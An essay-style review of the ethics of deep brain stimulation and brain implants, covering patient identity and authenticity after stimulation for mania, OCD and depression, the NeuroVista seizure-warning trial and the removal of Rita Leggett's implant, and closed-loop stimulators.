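Philosophers also disagree about what kind of problem the Dutch case presents. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. If so, respecting his competence could conflict with respecting his authenticity, because he was competent only with the device off but felt like himself only with it on.

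In *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009), Glannon had treated the case as a problem of autonomy. He found it paradoxical that a man could autonomously accept a treatment that would take away his autonomy, including his capacity to decide later whether to continue it.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative because it does not rest on the patient's own testimony. The objection is fair, but Kraemer offered the reading only as a possibility. A simpler explanation is that the patient could not bear to be bedridden. Glannon's reading requires no guess about how the patient felt, since his doctors reported the loss of competence. It doesn't explain why he accepted that loss, and a person may reasonably value other things more than keeping the power to decide.

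*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, argues that competence and authenticity are both necessary for autonomy, so the conflict lies within autonomy. If Kraemer is also right about how the patient felt, the patient was not fully autonomous with the device either on or off. That would weaken the authority of the choice his doctors relied on, which he made with the device off.

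Giving up the power to decide is not always puzzling, since anyone who accepts a general anaesthetic does so for a few hours. The Dutch patient gave it up indefinitely, but his doctors could in principle have turned the stimulation down from time to time and asked him again. Each check would have left him bedridden for a while and let him decide, while unstimulated, about a life he led mostly under stimulation.

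The Dutch patient was almost certainly the same person when manic as when calm, so he was choosing for himself. Had he become a different person when manic, someone might object that the calm man had no right to choose for him. But the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of numerical identity requires only overlapping chains of strong psychological connections, such as memories, intentions that lead to action, and lasting beliefs and desires. The connections are strong if a person keeps at least half as many from one day to the next as nearly everyone normally does. Pugh thinks it highly unlikely that stimulation would break enough of them to fall below that threshold.

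A worse problem would arise if a patient wanted the stimulator on whenever it was on, and off whenever it was off. Pugh doubts that doctors can always use current ideas of autonomy in medicine to determine which decision to respect. Richter thinks instructions that a patient wrote before treatment could help in a case of untreatable mania. But if only the patient's personality had changed, Richter thinks removing the device against his present wishes would be too intrusive, even if he had earlier asked for its removal.

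### Approval given after the change

Pugh distinguishes a change in how a patient behaves from a change in the values by which he judges his behaviour. In one case Pugh cites, stimulation made an elderly man aggressively hypersexual. Once the urges had passed, he admitted that he could not control them and did not want them. He could recognise the behaviour as a problem because his values had not changed. If the stimulation had changed his values too, he might not have seen a problem.

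A patient's approval is good evidence for a change only if he would be less likely to approve of a bad one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely he is to approve if the change is good, divided by how likely he is to approve if it is bad. People in a manic state tend to feel extremely well whatever is happening in their lives, so a manic patient is likely to approve in either case. The ratio is then close to one, and his doctors can learn almost nothing from his approval about whether the change was good for him, even if he is sincere. So when a device alters the judgment a patient uses to evaluate it, his approval afterward cannot by itself justify the change, and the same is true of a user's approval of an AI system that shapes his preferences.

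A case published in 1986, which Nautilus also describes, shows that a patient can want stimulation far more than she benefits from it, so frequent use of a device doesn't show that the treatment is succeeding. An American woman with chronic pain had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays signals, and a control unit that let her stimulate herself and adjust the current. She found high settings erotic. Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Eventually her family pressed her to seek help.

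A patient's judgement before the change is not decisive either. Someone who has been ill since her teens may be unable to imagine being well, and some psychiatric patients say afterwards that stimulation restored them. If only her earlier judgement counted, she could never discover that she had been wrong about what she wanted.

The best reply is that ordinary growth and medication also alter the judgement people later use to assess them. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that nearly everyone has to revise their narrative identity at some point, for example after a divorce or the death of a partner. They conclude that psychiatric stimulation raises ethical issues that are not fundamentally different from those in drug treatment or psychotherapy. They think it matters whether patients experience the changes as disruptive or as liberating. Leentjens (2021) likewise holds that established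 principles of medical ethics usually give enough guidance for neurological patients. In 2004 he and his colleagues had warned that views of competence at the time did not account for how stimulation could affect it.

Baylis argues that if every disruption of a person's story threatens her identity, then so does any serious illness, and it becomes trivial to say that stimulation does too.

This reply refutes the claim that a treatment is wrong simply because it alters the patient's judgment. Having children changes what people care about, and few would dismiss a mother's approval of her life for that reason. But the reply doesn't show that later approval is enough to justify the treatment. If the stimulation makes a change feel liberating, asking whether the patient finds it liberating raises the same problem again. When a friend joins a strict sect and says he has never been happier, people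 also consider whether he can explain the change, listen to objections and leave if he wants to.

The comparison with medication is imperfect too. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that patients can reduce or stop their drugs at once and can set aside what they learned in therapy, but depend largely on the doctor to change a stimulator's settings. Ordinary growth also tends to be slow and to involve experiences a person can think about, whereas two extra volts raised the German patient's well-being from 3 to 10 in one session. This is a difference of degree, since puberty and many drugs also change people without giving them reasons.

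The effect of stimulation on a patient's judgement is in one respect easier to check than the effect of growing up or being married, because doctors can turn the stimulator down and ask the patient again. The Dutch patient's choice carries more weight because he made it when he was not being stimulated. The check works less well when the untreated illness also distorts judgement. At 1 volt, for example, the German patient would have been answering with his anxiety at 8 out of 10.

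## Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression: patients who felt more themselves

Doctors operate on Parkinson's patients to restore movement, so they can usually count a change of mood or character as a side effect. Psychiatric patients have the operation to change how they think and feel, which makes side effects harder to distinguish from recovery. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) consists of recurring unwanted thoughts, repetitive acts such as washing or checking that a person feels driven to perform, or both. In severe cases these fill nearly all of a patient's waking hours. Someone who agrees to brain surgery for this wants to be different afterwards, so a change in her is not in itself a harm.

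### Eighteen patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder

About 10 per cent of people with OCD get no relief from drugs or cognitive behavioural therapy, and some of them try stimulation. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 18 such patients in Amsterdam, ten women and eight men, between 6 and 91 months after surgery. Their electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, the same part of the reward system as the German patient's. Eleven were responders, meaning their symptoms had improved enough for doctors to call the treatment successful. The researchers deliberately left "personality" undefined and asked patients whether they felt, thought or acted differently, and whether they had changed as a person.

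Thirteen patients said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one said she had become less herself. Some of the thirteen said they were now a completely different person, the one they had really been all along, while others said they were not a different person, because the changes showed who they were without OCD. A woman whom the researchers call Lea still had compulsions, but she felt that she was now in the foreground and they were in the background.

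Most patients had become more open and outspoken, while their convictions had stayed much the same. De Haan and colleagues think this explains some of the contradictory answers, since a patient who identifies with his convictions will say he hasn't changed, while one who judges by his behavior will say he has. Peter, who had been severely ill for decades, said he had not changed as a person but had to get used to himself. He would hear himself accept an invitation and think, "Is that me?"

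Patients changed at very different speeds. Adrian had been ill since he was 13. Within minutes of the stimulator being turned on, he was so different that somebody asked whether he had noticed, and he hadn't until then. He estimated that he lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions, and he called himself Adrian-1 before the operation and Adrian-2 after it. Peter had to wait a very long time before stimulation helped him. Once clinicians find good settings, though, stimulation usually works faster than other therapies, which gives patients and their families less time to adapt. Patients also find it harder to see a sudden change as their own achievement.

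Stimulation was not the only possible cause of these changes. Patients at this hospital also had cognitive behavioural therapy, many still took medication, and they all received close attention from specialists. In a trial of stimulation for depression that de Haan and colleagues cite, 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation over 16 weeks, compared with 2 of 14 who received sham stimulation. Another small trial did find a difference between real and sham stimulation. The figure of 13 out of 18 is also not an estimate of how often patients feel more themselves, because the researchers chose patients for variety and therapists sometimes recommended those with unusual experiences.

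The result still contrasts with Schüpbach's Parkinson's study, in which 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Both groups became more direct, more irritable and freer with their opinions. De Haan and colleagues suggest that losing inhibition corrects the excessive caution of people with OCD, but can more easily go too far in people with Parkinson's, who were not overly cautious to begin with.

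### Changes that patients or relatives rejected

Even patients who felt more themselves overall sometimes felt that a particular change was not their own. A stronger sex drive was common, and some welcomed it as a return to normal, but one woman said she felt "as if there was someone standing next to me who has this". Her therapist changed the settings and the feeling went away. She was also the one patient who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was unlike her.

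Nine patients thought their new assertiveness was their own, and three felt it did not fit them. A patient called Janet was torn. She spoke her mind more and had lost friends over it, she was less interested in other people, and she could no longer concentrate on a magazine. She disliked much of this, so she was not simply expressing approval when she said it was closer to who she really was. She thought OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

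Adrian thought he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt, "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops, missed the signs that he was annoying people, and told friends about the latest research on brain stimulation without asking about their lives. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came back at once. He and his wife could both be right, because he had been ill since boyhood and had OCD when she married him.

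### Depression, before and after surgery

De Haan's patients had to compare themselves with a self they remembered. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed people both before surgery and 9 to 11 months after stimulation began. They spoke to six patients in an Australian trial and five caregivers (four spouses and one parent). One patient found a second interview too burdensome, so there were 21 interviews in all. The patients had received their depression diagnoses 18 years earlier on average. The electrodes were in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure deep in the brain. The devices were open-loop, unlike the self-adjusting ones that other researchers have tried for depression.

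Before surgery, most patients worried more that the treatment would fail than that they would become someone else. One man, Christopher, wondered whether he might come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. Afterwards he said he was the person he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver had said before the surgery that she would settle for 25 per cent of the old Christopher. She found him more like the man she remembered but a little more self-centred, which she attributed to the years when everything had revolved around his illness.

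Only two patients had a marked benefit that lasted for months, and they described getting their earlier self back. Patients with smaller or briefer benefits caught glimpses of theirs. Even those who improved most felt far from the person they wanted to be, someone with friends and a job who was happier with how they looked. During manic episodes caused by the stimulation, one patient acted out of character and felt unlike herself.

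Couples had to renegotiate relationships they had organised around the illness. One husband had made all the decisions for ten years, and before the operation he predicted that he would find it hard to give that up. Nine months later his wife was making plans and wanted her independence, and he was still working out his role. He called the relationship more complex than before, but also more equal. He could now sometimes let himself have a bad day, which he could not do when she was severely depressed.

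Personality questionnaires have given mixed results on whether the earlier self returns. Thomson and colleagues describe a trial in which 21 patients' depression improved but their scores on five broad traits did not change over five years. The trial's researchers suggested a "scar effect", in which long depression permanently alters personality. In another trial, with 22 patients, neuroticism fell and extraversion rose within 15 months as their depression improved. The two trials stimulated different parts of the brain, and interviews with six patients cannot show which result is more typical. If depression does leave such a scar, even someone who fell ill as an adult can recover only part of her earlier self.

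### Which self to compare with

Five of those six patients had become depressed as adults, so they and their spouses could remember an adult self from before the illness. People with OCD often have no such self for them or a spouse to remember. Acevedo, Castle and colleagues interviewed six patients in Melbourne and six family members for *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023). Before treatment, the patients were 38 on average and had been ill for an average of 24 years, so the illness had typically begun at about 14. Patients reported feeling more like who they truly were, and none felt strange to themselves. But they spoke more of discovering a self than of recovering one, and all of them grieved for lost years. One wished the operation had come at 20 instead of 54.

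Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the term "personality change" is misleading because stimulation lets the self emerge, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They interviewed only patients who had responded to treatment, and even then one patient noticed little change and two carers had hoped for more. When someone has been ill since she was 14, nobody knows what she would have been like as an adult without the illness, so nobody can check whether her personality after surgery was there all along or is new.

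Patients most often compare themselves with who they were before the illness. Nine of the 18 in Amsterdam did this to work out which changes were their own. The comparison suits people who fell ill as adults, but one of these men had to compare himself with the boy he was in his last year of primary school, and becoming that boy again would hardly be recovery for a grown man. Some patients therefore try to picture who they would have become without the illness. When Adrian noticed himself doing something his father used to do, he took it as a sign of the natural Adrian. That is weak evidence, since sons often differ from their fathers. The imagined healthy adult would also lack anything good that came out of the illness. One of Acevedo's patients now works supporting other people with mental illness, and she values what she went through because it helps her do that job.

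The self a patient wants to be fits the purpose of the treatment better. She can also describe it before surgery, before stimulation could have shaped her wishes. But after years of illness her hopes may be modest. One of the depressed patients wanted only to be "a regular person with a regular job". Her later wishes may be richer, but she will have formed them under stimulation. A patient can also feel closer to her real self and further from the self she would like to be, as Janet did. A patient's wishes are therefore a better guide to whether the treatment succeeded than to whether a trait is her own.

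The self that other people recognise depends on when they met the patient. One man's sister, six years older, had known him before his compulsions started, and she told him that she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy again. Adrian's wife had not known her husband before his compulsions. Janet's friends thought she was no longer Janet, but they had befriended her when she still put up with unfriendly remarks.

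A clinic can rely on different selves for different purposes. People who knew the patient before the illness can help it judge whether a trait is new, and the goals she set before surgery can help it judge whether the operation was worth it. De Haan and colleagues doubt that therapists need a full theory of personal identity. They want therapists to ask patients whether the changes fit them, find out whether the family disagrees, and consider adjusting the settings before telling anyone to adapt. Adjustment solved the problem for the woman with the unwanted sex drive but not for Adrian, because every setting that spared his wife embarrassment brought back his compulsions. Even if the couple had known which Adrian was the true one, they would still have had to decide whether he would live with the compulsions or she with the embarrassment.

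### Relatives as observers in trials

Psychiatric trials often accept only patients who have family support. Boulicault, Goering and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, asked what that support consists of. Between 6 and 14 years after implantation, they interviewed seven American patients (four with depression and three with OCD) and, separately, one relative or partner of each. They then compared each patient's account with that of the relative or partner.

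Boulicault and colleagues use the term epistemic support for relatives' help in finding out what the device is doing. They argue that researchers overlook this help, while expecting relatives to give practical and emotional support. One man did not realise he was getting better until his wife and daughter remarked that he was smiling more, which he described as "kind of healing" to hear. Another patient's husband sat in while the team tested settings on her. When he saw her tire and start answering "better" to everything, he pressed her to say whether it really was better, because the team would send her home with that setting. Relatives also seem to notice more changes. In a study of 27 Parkinson's patients that de Haan and colleagues review, six patients thought they had changed, while ten caregivers thought the patient had. Boulicault and colleagues want researchers to collect relatives'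 observations formally in trials and recognise them as a contribution to the research.

The patients disagreed about who could best judge whether the settings needed changing. Three chose themselves, and one thought his family would be more objective. The woman whose husband sat in on the tests ranked herself first and him a close second, and estimated that he was right about 75 per cent of the time.

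That husband also shows how an observer can go too far. He developed what he called "a nasty habit of translating for her", until the doctors were talking to him even when she had asked the question. He secretly checked her controller while she slept to make sure the device was on. When the sale of their house went badly and she was furious, he asked her whether the device was on. She felt attacked, and she couldn't respond in kind because he had no device. His question treated her anger as an equipment fault when she had a good reason to be angry. Seven years after her surgery, her family still would not leave her alone with her newborn son.

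Many people worry that involving families will put pressure on a vulnerable patient. Boulicault and colleagues reply that autonomy does not require deciding alone. Most of their interviewees described relatives as partners in the decision, and shutting out a trusted partner can leave a patient less able to decide for herself. They think the kind of influence matters as well as the amount. This answers the worry about pressure well, but relatives also have their own interests, which can differ from the patient's even without any pressure. One wife worried much more than her husband about what the implant might cost them after the trial. Adrian's wife had to go out with him in public. A carer who has run the household for ten years may lose authority when the patient recovers.

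Those interests affect a relative's verdict more than they affect her observations. A clinician can ask Adrian about "he talks to strangers in shops", whereas "this is not the man I married" mixes his wife's observations with her own loss. Trials could therefore ask relatives to describe specific behaviour and hear from the patient separately. The patient could also decide who may see the controller.

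Some patients have no relative who could take this role. Boulicault and colleagues could recruit only patients with someone close who was willing to be interviewed, so their study probably missed relationships that broke down. One of the depressed patients in Australia had no caregiver, and clinicians made all adjustments to that patient's stimulation in hospital. One setting affected the patient's thinking enough that the patient would have had trouble changing it back alone at home.

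## A seizure-warning implant: one patient merged with it, another was distressed by it

An implant that researchers tested in Australia from 2010 warned people with epilepsy of likely seizures but did not stimulate the brain. One participant said that it had become her, and another said that it left her with no control. When a patient with a stimulator feels changed, the current may be acting directly on circuits that affect mood and motivation, but that cannot explain what these two participants reported.

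### How the warnings worked

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed the device for people whose seizures persist despite treatment. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) puts them at 30 to 40 per cent of everyone with epilepsy. The company's first human trial had 15 participants. Each regularly had 2 to 12 seizures a month, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sent the recordings wirelessly to a handheld unit.

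The warnings began only after months of recording. At first the signals looked so strange that the researchers almost abandoned the trial, according to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. They later realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery, and the signals settled within a couple of months. Once the device had recorded perhaps half a dozen of a participant's typical seizures, the researchers could fit a forecasting algorithm to that person's brain activity. The handheld unit then showed a red light and beeped when a seizure was likely. The system worked remarkably well for three of the ten people who completed the trial.

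A warning could prevent a seizure only if the user acted on it, for example by taking a drug. This may be why writers classify the device differently. Gilbert and colleagues call it closed-loop, while Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, calls it open-loop. The loop from the brain to the device and back was completed only if the user saw the warning light, decided to act and took a pill.

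### Six participants

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 participants, five in person and one by email. Four felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1, for instance, could get on with activities such as cricket, though he did not think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the signals and "just kept on doing my own thing". Patient 3 felt she had lost control and became depressed.

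Patient 6, by contrast, identified with the device most strongly. She said it was "like an alien at first", but she grew used to having it beside her day and night. "It became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself." She slept better, could bake and take a bath safely, and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

Patient 6 is almost certainly Rita Leggett, who later spoke to journalists under her own name. Leggett was the sixth and last participant Gilbert reached, although her number in the trial was 14. Patient 6 spoke of being "more capable of making good decisions", and the Star-Telegram quotes a nearly identical remark by Leggett from a later case report.

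Patient 3 had had seizures since she was 16 and had coped by pretending her epilepsy did not exist. The handheld unit was "always beeping and always red". Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but with it she felt strange all the time. She also became depressed, and recognised the feeling because she had been very depressed once before.

Gilbert and colleagues attribute her distress to her self-image. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and the alarms were repeated evidence that she was one. Leggett did not have this self-image, since she had long regarded epilepsy as an opponent that caused her depression and anguish.

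The number of alarms may explain her distress as much as the clash with her self-image does. Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, also found that her implant went off almost constantly, and she thought it was broken. She was having more than 100 seizures a day, most of them tiny, and neither she nor her doctors had known, according to Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* and *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* Her story is so close to Patient 3's that it may not be a separate case. A hundred seizures a day is one every 14 minutes on average. Leggett expected about 15 minutes' notice of each seizure, and if Galvin's warnings came equally early, her warning light would have been on almost all the time.

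Galvin's alarms were accurate, but her light was nearly always red, so it could not help her decide when to take a pill or when it was safe to go out. She could do little with the alarms except learn how ill she was. Leggett had about three seizures a month before the implant, so her light was usually not red, and she could plan her day around it.

### What the interviews can support

Gilbert's team apply a distinction they had drawn in Parkinson's patients, between deteriorative and restorative estrangement. They class Patient 3's estrangement as deteriorative because she felt powerless. They link Leggett with restorative estrangement, and cite her remark that "nothing could stop me" as a sign that she misjudged her abilities.

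That label does not fit Leggett well. She said she had found herself, and much of her confidence was justified because her seizures had stopped. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a person can be estranged without noticing it, but the interviews contain no evidence from relatives or her behaviour that Leggett was. The paper's conclusion mentions only one patient who reported estrangement.

Their recommendations follow mainly from Patient 3's case. They want researchers to study whether such effects last, and clinics to measure patients' self-image before surgery and prepare them for a sudden change in it. More controversially, they suggest that researchers may refuse to implant the device in people who already have problems with their self-image in relation to their illness. They argue that this would not deny anyone treatment, because an experimental trial is not treatment.

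Applied strictly, the exclusion might have ruled out Leggett too. She had hated her epilepsy all her life and been depressed by it, yet she benefited more than almost anyone. Gilbert and colleagues also cite research in which self-image changed more in people whose seizures had begun in or before adolescence, but both women's seizures had begun that early. A better approach might have been to use the months of recording before the warnings began. Researchers could have counted a participant's seizures, told her privately what they had found, and discussed with her whether she wanted an alarm for each one.

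Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is, and that it is difficult to isolate the cause of the changes. Leggett was first interviewed in 2015, two years after surgeons removed her implant, so she described life with it while mourning its loss. Clonazepam, the drug she took after a warning, also treats panic disorder and may have added to her sense of calm. Gilbert has also noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from participants in trials like this one when their results were poor.

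One of his co-authors, Judy Illes, doubts that such devices change who a person is or fundamentally perceives herself to be, The Day reports. On this view, Leggett's life changed because she gained control over a ruinous illness, and another way of gaining that control might have done the same.

### The removal of Leggett's implant

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case report by Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, follows one participant through interviews over six years. Later papers call her Patient R. According to Star-Telegram, which quotes the report at length and names her as Leggett, she had no seizures during the two-year trial. When the warning light turned red, she took clonazepam early enough for it to work.

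NeuroVista had spent 70 million dollars on the device and the trial when it ran out of money in 2013. Investors were uneasy about a product that required brain surgery. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and without the company nobody would deal with a flat battery, a broken wire or an infection. Leggett tried to buy her implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last participant to give hers up.

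Her seizures came back. She cried over her lost independence and felt that she had left something behind. Nobody offered her counselling after the trial. When a journalist visited her in 2020, she started crying as soon as the device came up.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook call the harm "agential discontinuity", meaning she lost a capacity to plan and act that she had gained with the implant. They believe hers is the first reported case in which removing a BCI caused lasting harm of this kind. Much of the later argument about removal therefore depends on one woman's testimony, and Gilbert had criticised the literature on deep brain stimulation for relying on a few striking cases.

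There is little other evidence to compare with hers. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on the removal of neural implants, 66 of them about DBS and only 7 about BCIs. Of these publications, 83 per cent gave medical complications as a reason for removal, while only seven discussed identity as an integral part of the question. None reported systematically assessing patients' psychological state before and after removal. The review also wrongly describes Leggett's device as stimulating the brain to prevent seizures, when it only warned of them.

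### Whether removal harmed her person

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook argue that Leggett lost something more personal than property or a service when the company took back her device. In their view, she and the device had formed a new "symbiotic" person after the operation, and the company treated this person as less than a full legal person when it overrode her objections. They appeal to the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ienca compares removing such a device without consent to removing an organ without consent, and would allow it only when medically necessary.

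The Charter did not govern an operation in Melbourne, so the argument is better understood as a proposal about what the law should protect. It also depends on having a reason to treat the device as part of her. According to *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), Cassinadri and Ienca had argued in an earlier paper that the device was part of her extended mind because it met conditions much like those for Otto's notebook, including constant coupling, trust and dependence.

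Cassinadri develops this position by considering both the abilities Leggett gained in planning, deciding and regulating herself and her experience of the device as part of her. He contrasts her with the patient whom the same kind of device had estranged from their own sense of self, so on his account a physical connection to the brain does not by itself make a device part of someone. He then defines a violation of mental integrity as an interference that lacks consent, bypasses the person's reasoning and causes mental harm. If the device began to manipulate its user, protecting her biological mind and self would take priority over protecting the device.

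The claim that a new person came into being is hard to accept literally, since Leggett, who mourned the device, remembered choosing it, using it and losing it. It makes more sense as a claim about narrative identity. Leggett had come to think of herself as someone who could rely on her own decisions, and removing the device took away the basis for that belief.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that she lost a function, not a part of herself. If a pill had stopped her seizures and the manufacturer had withdrawn it, she would have lost the same independence and perhaps grieved as deeply, but few people would say the pill had been part of her. She called the device part of her, but she also compared it to a teddy bear and spoke of it as if it were a partner, and people can grieve for a partner who was never literally part of them.

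Offering a patient an equally good replacement would be one way to separate these possibilities. If she still felt that part of her was missing, the loss of function could not be the whole explanation. Leggett said that what she had lost "could never be replaced", but nobody could offer her another working device.

The case of Ian Burkhart, a paralysed American, suggests that everyday dependence affects how hard it is to lose an implant. He used one to move his hand for seven and a half years, until funding ran out and he had to have it removed in 2021. He was sad but remained positive about the experience. According to Gulf News, it helped that he had only been able to use the system in the laboratory, a couple of times a week. His scalp had also become infected, which would have made the device easier to give up.

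Accounts also differ on whether Leggett was forced to have the implant removed. Vooijs and colleagues say that she eventually consented. But if her only alternative was to keep a device that would soon stop working, her consent was hardly free in the sense that matters to her defenders. If the company could not have kept the device working, though, she lacked a choice partly because the company was insolvent, and not only because of a decision to overrule her.

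The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, whose view Zhao and Lin also report, thinks existing rights such as bodily integrity protect against the main threats from neurotechnology. This seems right about surgery to remove an implant, since a surgeon ordinarily may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, whether or not the implant is part of her mind. But a right to refuse surgery would only have let Leggett keep the hardware. She also needed someone to keep it working, and the claim that it had become part of her better supports that demand.

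### Ownership, upkeep and renewed consent

One proposal is to change who owns the device. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, ask whether a manufacturer should keep property rights in an implant, and in the AI that runs it, once the implant has become part of someone's body. They point out that, since the abolition of slavery, the law has held that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. They are mainly concerned with future consumer implants, which they fear will come with monthly subscriptions and "app stores" for the brain.

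Owning the implant would have settled whether NeuroVista could demand it back, but it would not have given Leggett a new battery or a technician. A rule for implants would therefore also have to cover software, spare parts and repairs. People who had come to depend on an AI system would also need continued support if the company withdrew it.

Trial agreements and consent forms don't usually cover maintenance after the trial, according to the BMJ's medical ethics blog. Insurers can refuse to pay because the device is still experimental, and manufacturers can stop making compatible parts. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for what follows when participants lose a working device and their illness or disability returns.

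Ethicists disagree about how far researchers' duties to participants extend. Some ethicists reviewed by Vooijs and colleagues argue that researchers have a duty not to abandon people who accepted brain surgery for the sake of science, and must give anyone who benefits continued access to the device. Others reply that promising lifelong care could make such trials too expensive to run. Participants may also have to pay to have their implants removed. One study in the review put the average cost of removing a DBS system at about 12,700 dollars.

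The objection about cost is serious, but it applies mainly to a promise of unlimited support. Before the first operation, a sponsor could set aside money for removal and for a fixed period of maintenance. This would matter most in a case like NeuroVista's, because patients have little protection if the only company responsible for their support goes bankrupt.

Participants often sign a consent form before surgery that says the device will come out when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when given, but argue that it may no longer justify removal years later, because nobody can know when signing what living with the device will be like. If the device becomes part of how a participant acts and understands herself, she is then deciding about something different from the equipment described on the form.

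They concede that many experiences, including childbirth and serious illness, change people in ways they could not have foreseen. They think some long-term implants differ in combining a direct connection to the brain, lasting dependence, and the user's experience of the device as part of her own agency. They also consider the objection that people can bind their future selves, as when they leave instructions about medical care. They reply that such instructions do not usually override the wishes of a patient who is still competent and has changed her mind.

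That reply works even for a participant who feels no attachment to her implant, because a competent patient's refusal of surgery counts whatever her reasons. Some of the ethicists in the review go further, holding that consent to implantation never amounts to consent to removal, so a patient may refuse even when the device is infected. A patient's attachment is still relevant to how much effort others should make to keep the device working.

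Zhao and Lin propose that researchers ask a participant for consent again once she can use the device reliably, when she says it has affected her life or sense of self, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she wants to keep the device or have it removed. Leaving the study would no longer automatically mean having the implant removed. If the device had become part of how she lives, she would keep it by default, unless it was unsafe or nobody could support it. Zhao and Lin developed the proposal for China, which approved an invasive BCI for clinical use in March 2026. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing such implants but has no corresponding arrangement for keeping them.

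Their procedure would probably not have saved Leggett's device. She depended on it and wanted to keep it, but the procedure also takes into account whether there is a realistic plan for batteries, software and clinical monitoring, and there was none once NeuroVista was gone. The device would probably still have been removed, but with psychological support and an acknowledgement of her loss. She received sympathy from the people involved, but no counselling.

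A presumption in favour of keeping an implant is also riskier when the device stimulates the brain. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman with OCD whose symptoms did not improve but who felt much happier and asked for the stimulation to continue. Another woman, with severe depression, refused to give up her stimulator despite suicide attempts linked to the treatment. The stimulation might have influenced both women's wish to keep their implants, as well as the German patient's request for a higher voltage. Leggett's device did not stimulate her brain, so there is less reason to discount her wish to keep it, although relief from seizures gave her strong reasons to overlook its risks.

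Repeated consent would also have given Galvin a formal chance to say that she wanted the device out. She had complained about it but felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously. During the trial, she told a journalist that her life was fine when it was not. She was greatly relieved when the device was removed, but she still knew how often she had seizures. Her confidence was shaken, and for a time she no longer wanted to leave home.

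## Closed-loop stimulators: who acts when the device adjusts itself

The seizure-warning implant left its user to act on each warning. Doctors can also treat epilepsy with a stimulator that responds on its own. When it detects brain activity that may signal a seizure, it immediately delivers a burst of current, and the patient may not know it has done so.

Closed-loop stimulators are appealing largely because they leave the patient less to do. But if a device adjusts its own stimulation and that changes what she feels or does, it is hard to say whether she, the device, or both are acting.

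### Three control loops

Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) treats epilepsy that drugs don't control. A surgeon places electrodes where the seizures start and fits a small stimulator into the skull. The electrodes record continuously. The doctor looks through stored recordings for a pattern that tends to appear as a seizure begins, and programs the device to detect it. Researchers call such a pattern a biomarker, a measurable signal that stands in for a symptom. Whenever the device detects the pattern, it sends a brief burst of current. The doctor chooses the strength of the current and which electrode contacts deliver it.

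The patient's brain activity determines when the device delivers a burst. The device's settings stay as the doctor left them until she reviews new recordings and changes the pattern or the current. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the system in 2013, and by 2021 more than 3,000 patients had one, according to Taylor & Francis, which published a study of its users.

Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease respond to beta oscillations, a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second that varies through the day and tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. Electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus record the rhythm. The generator raises the current when the rhythm is strong and lowers it when the rhythm is weak. The clinician sets the thresholds and the current's upper and lower limits. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues,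 2025) lists eleven studies of such systems, none with more than 13 Parkinson's patients. In February 2025 the FDA approved an adaptive stimulator made by Medtronic, so American patients no longer need to join a trial to get one.

Depression was harder to treat this way because nobody had found a signal that reliably rose and fell with it. Two large trials of constant stimulation had also been stopped early because patients receiving real stimulation did no better than controls, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. One possible reason is that patients differ in where and when they need stimulation.

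*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a stimulator built for one patient, a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood and had not improved with drugs or electroconvulsive therapy. For ten days she had ten temporary electrodes in brain regions involved in emotion, and she filled in mood scales 335 times. The researchers sorted her ratings into a worse state and a better one, then used machine learning to find brain activity that distinguished them. The strength of fast oscillations (gamma power) in the amygdala, a structure important in emotion, was enough on its own to tell the two states apart, with an average accuracy of 77 per cent.

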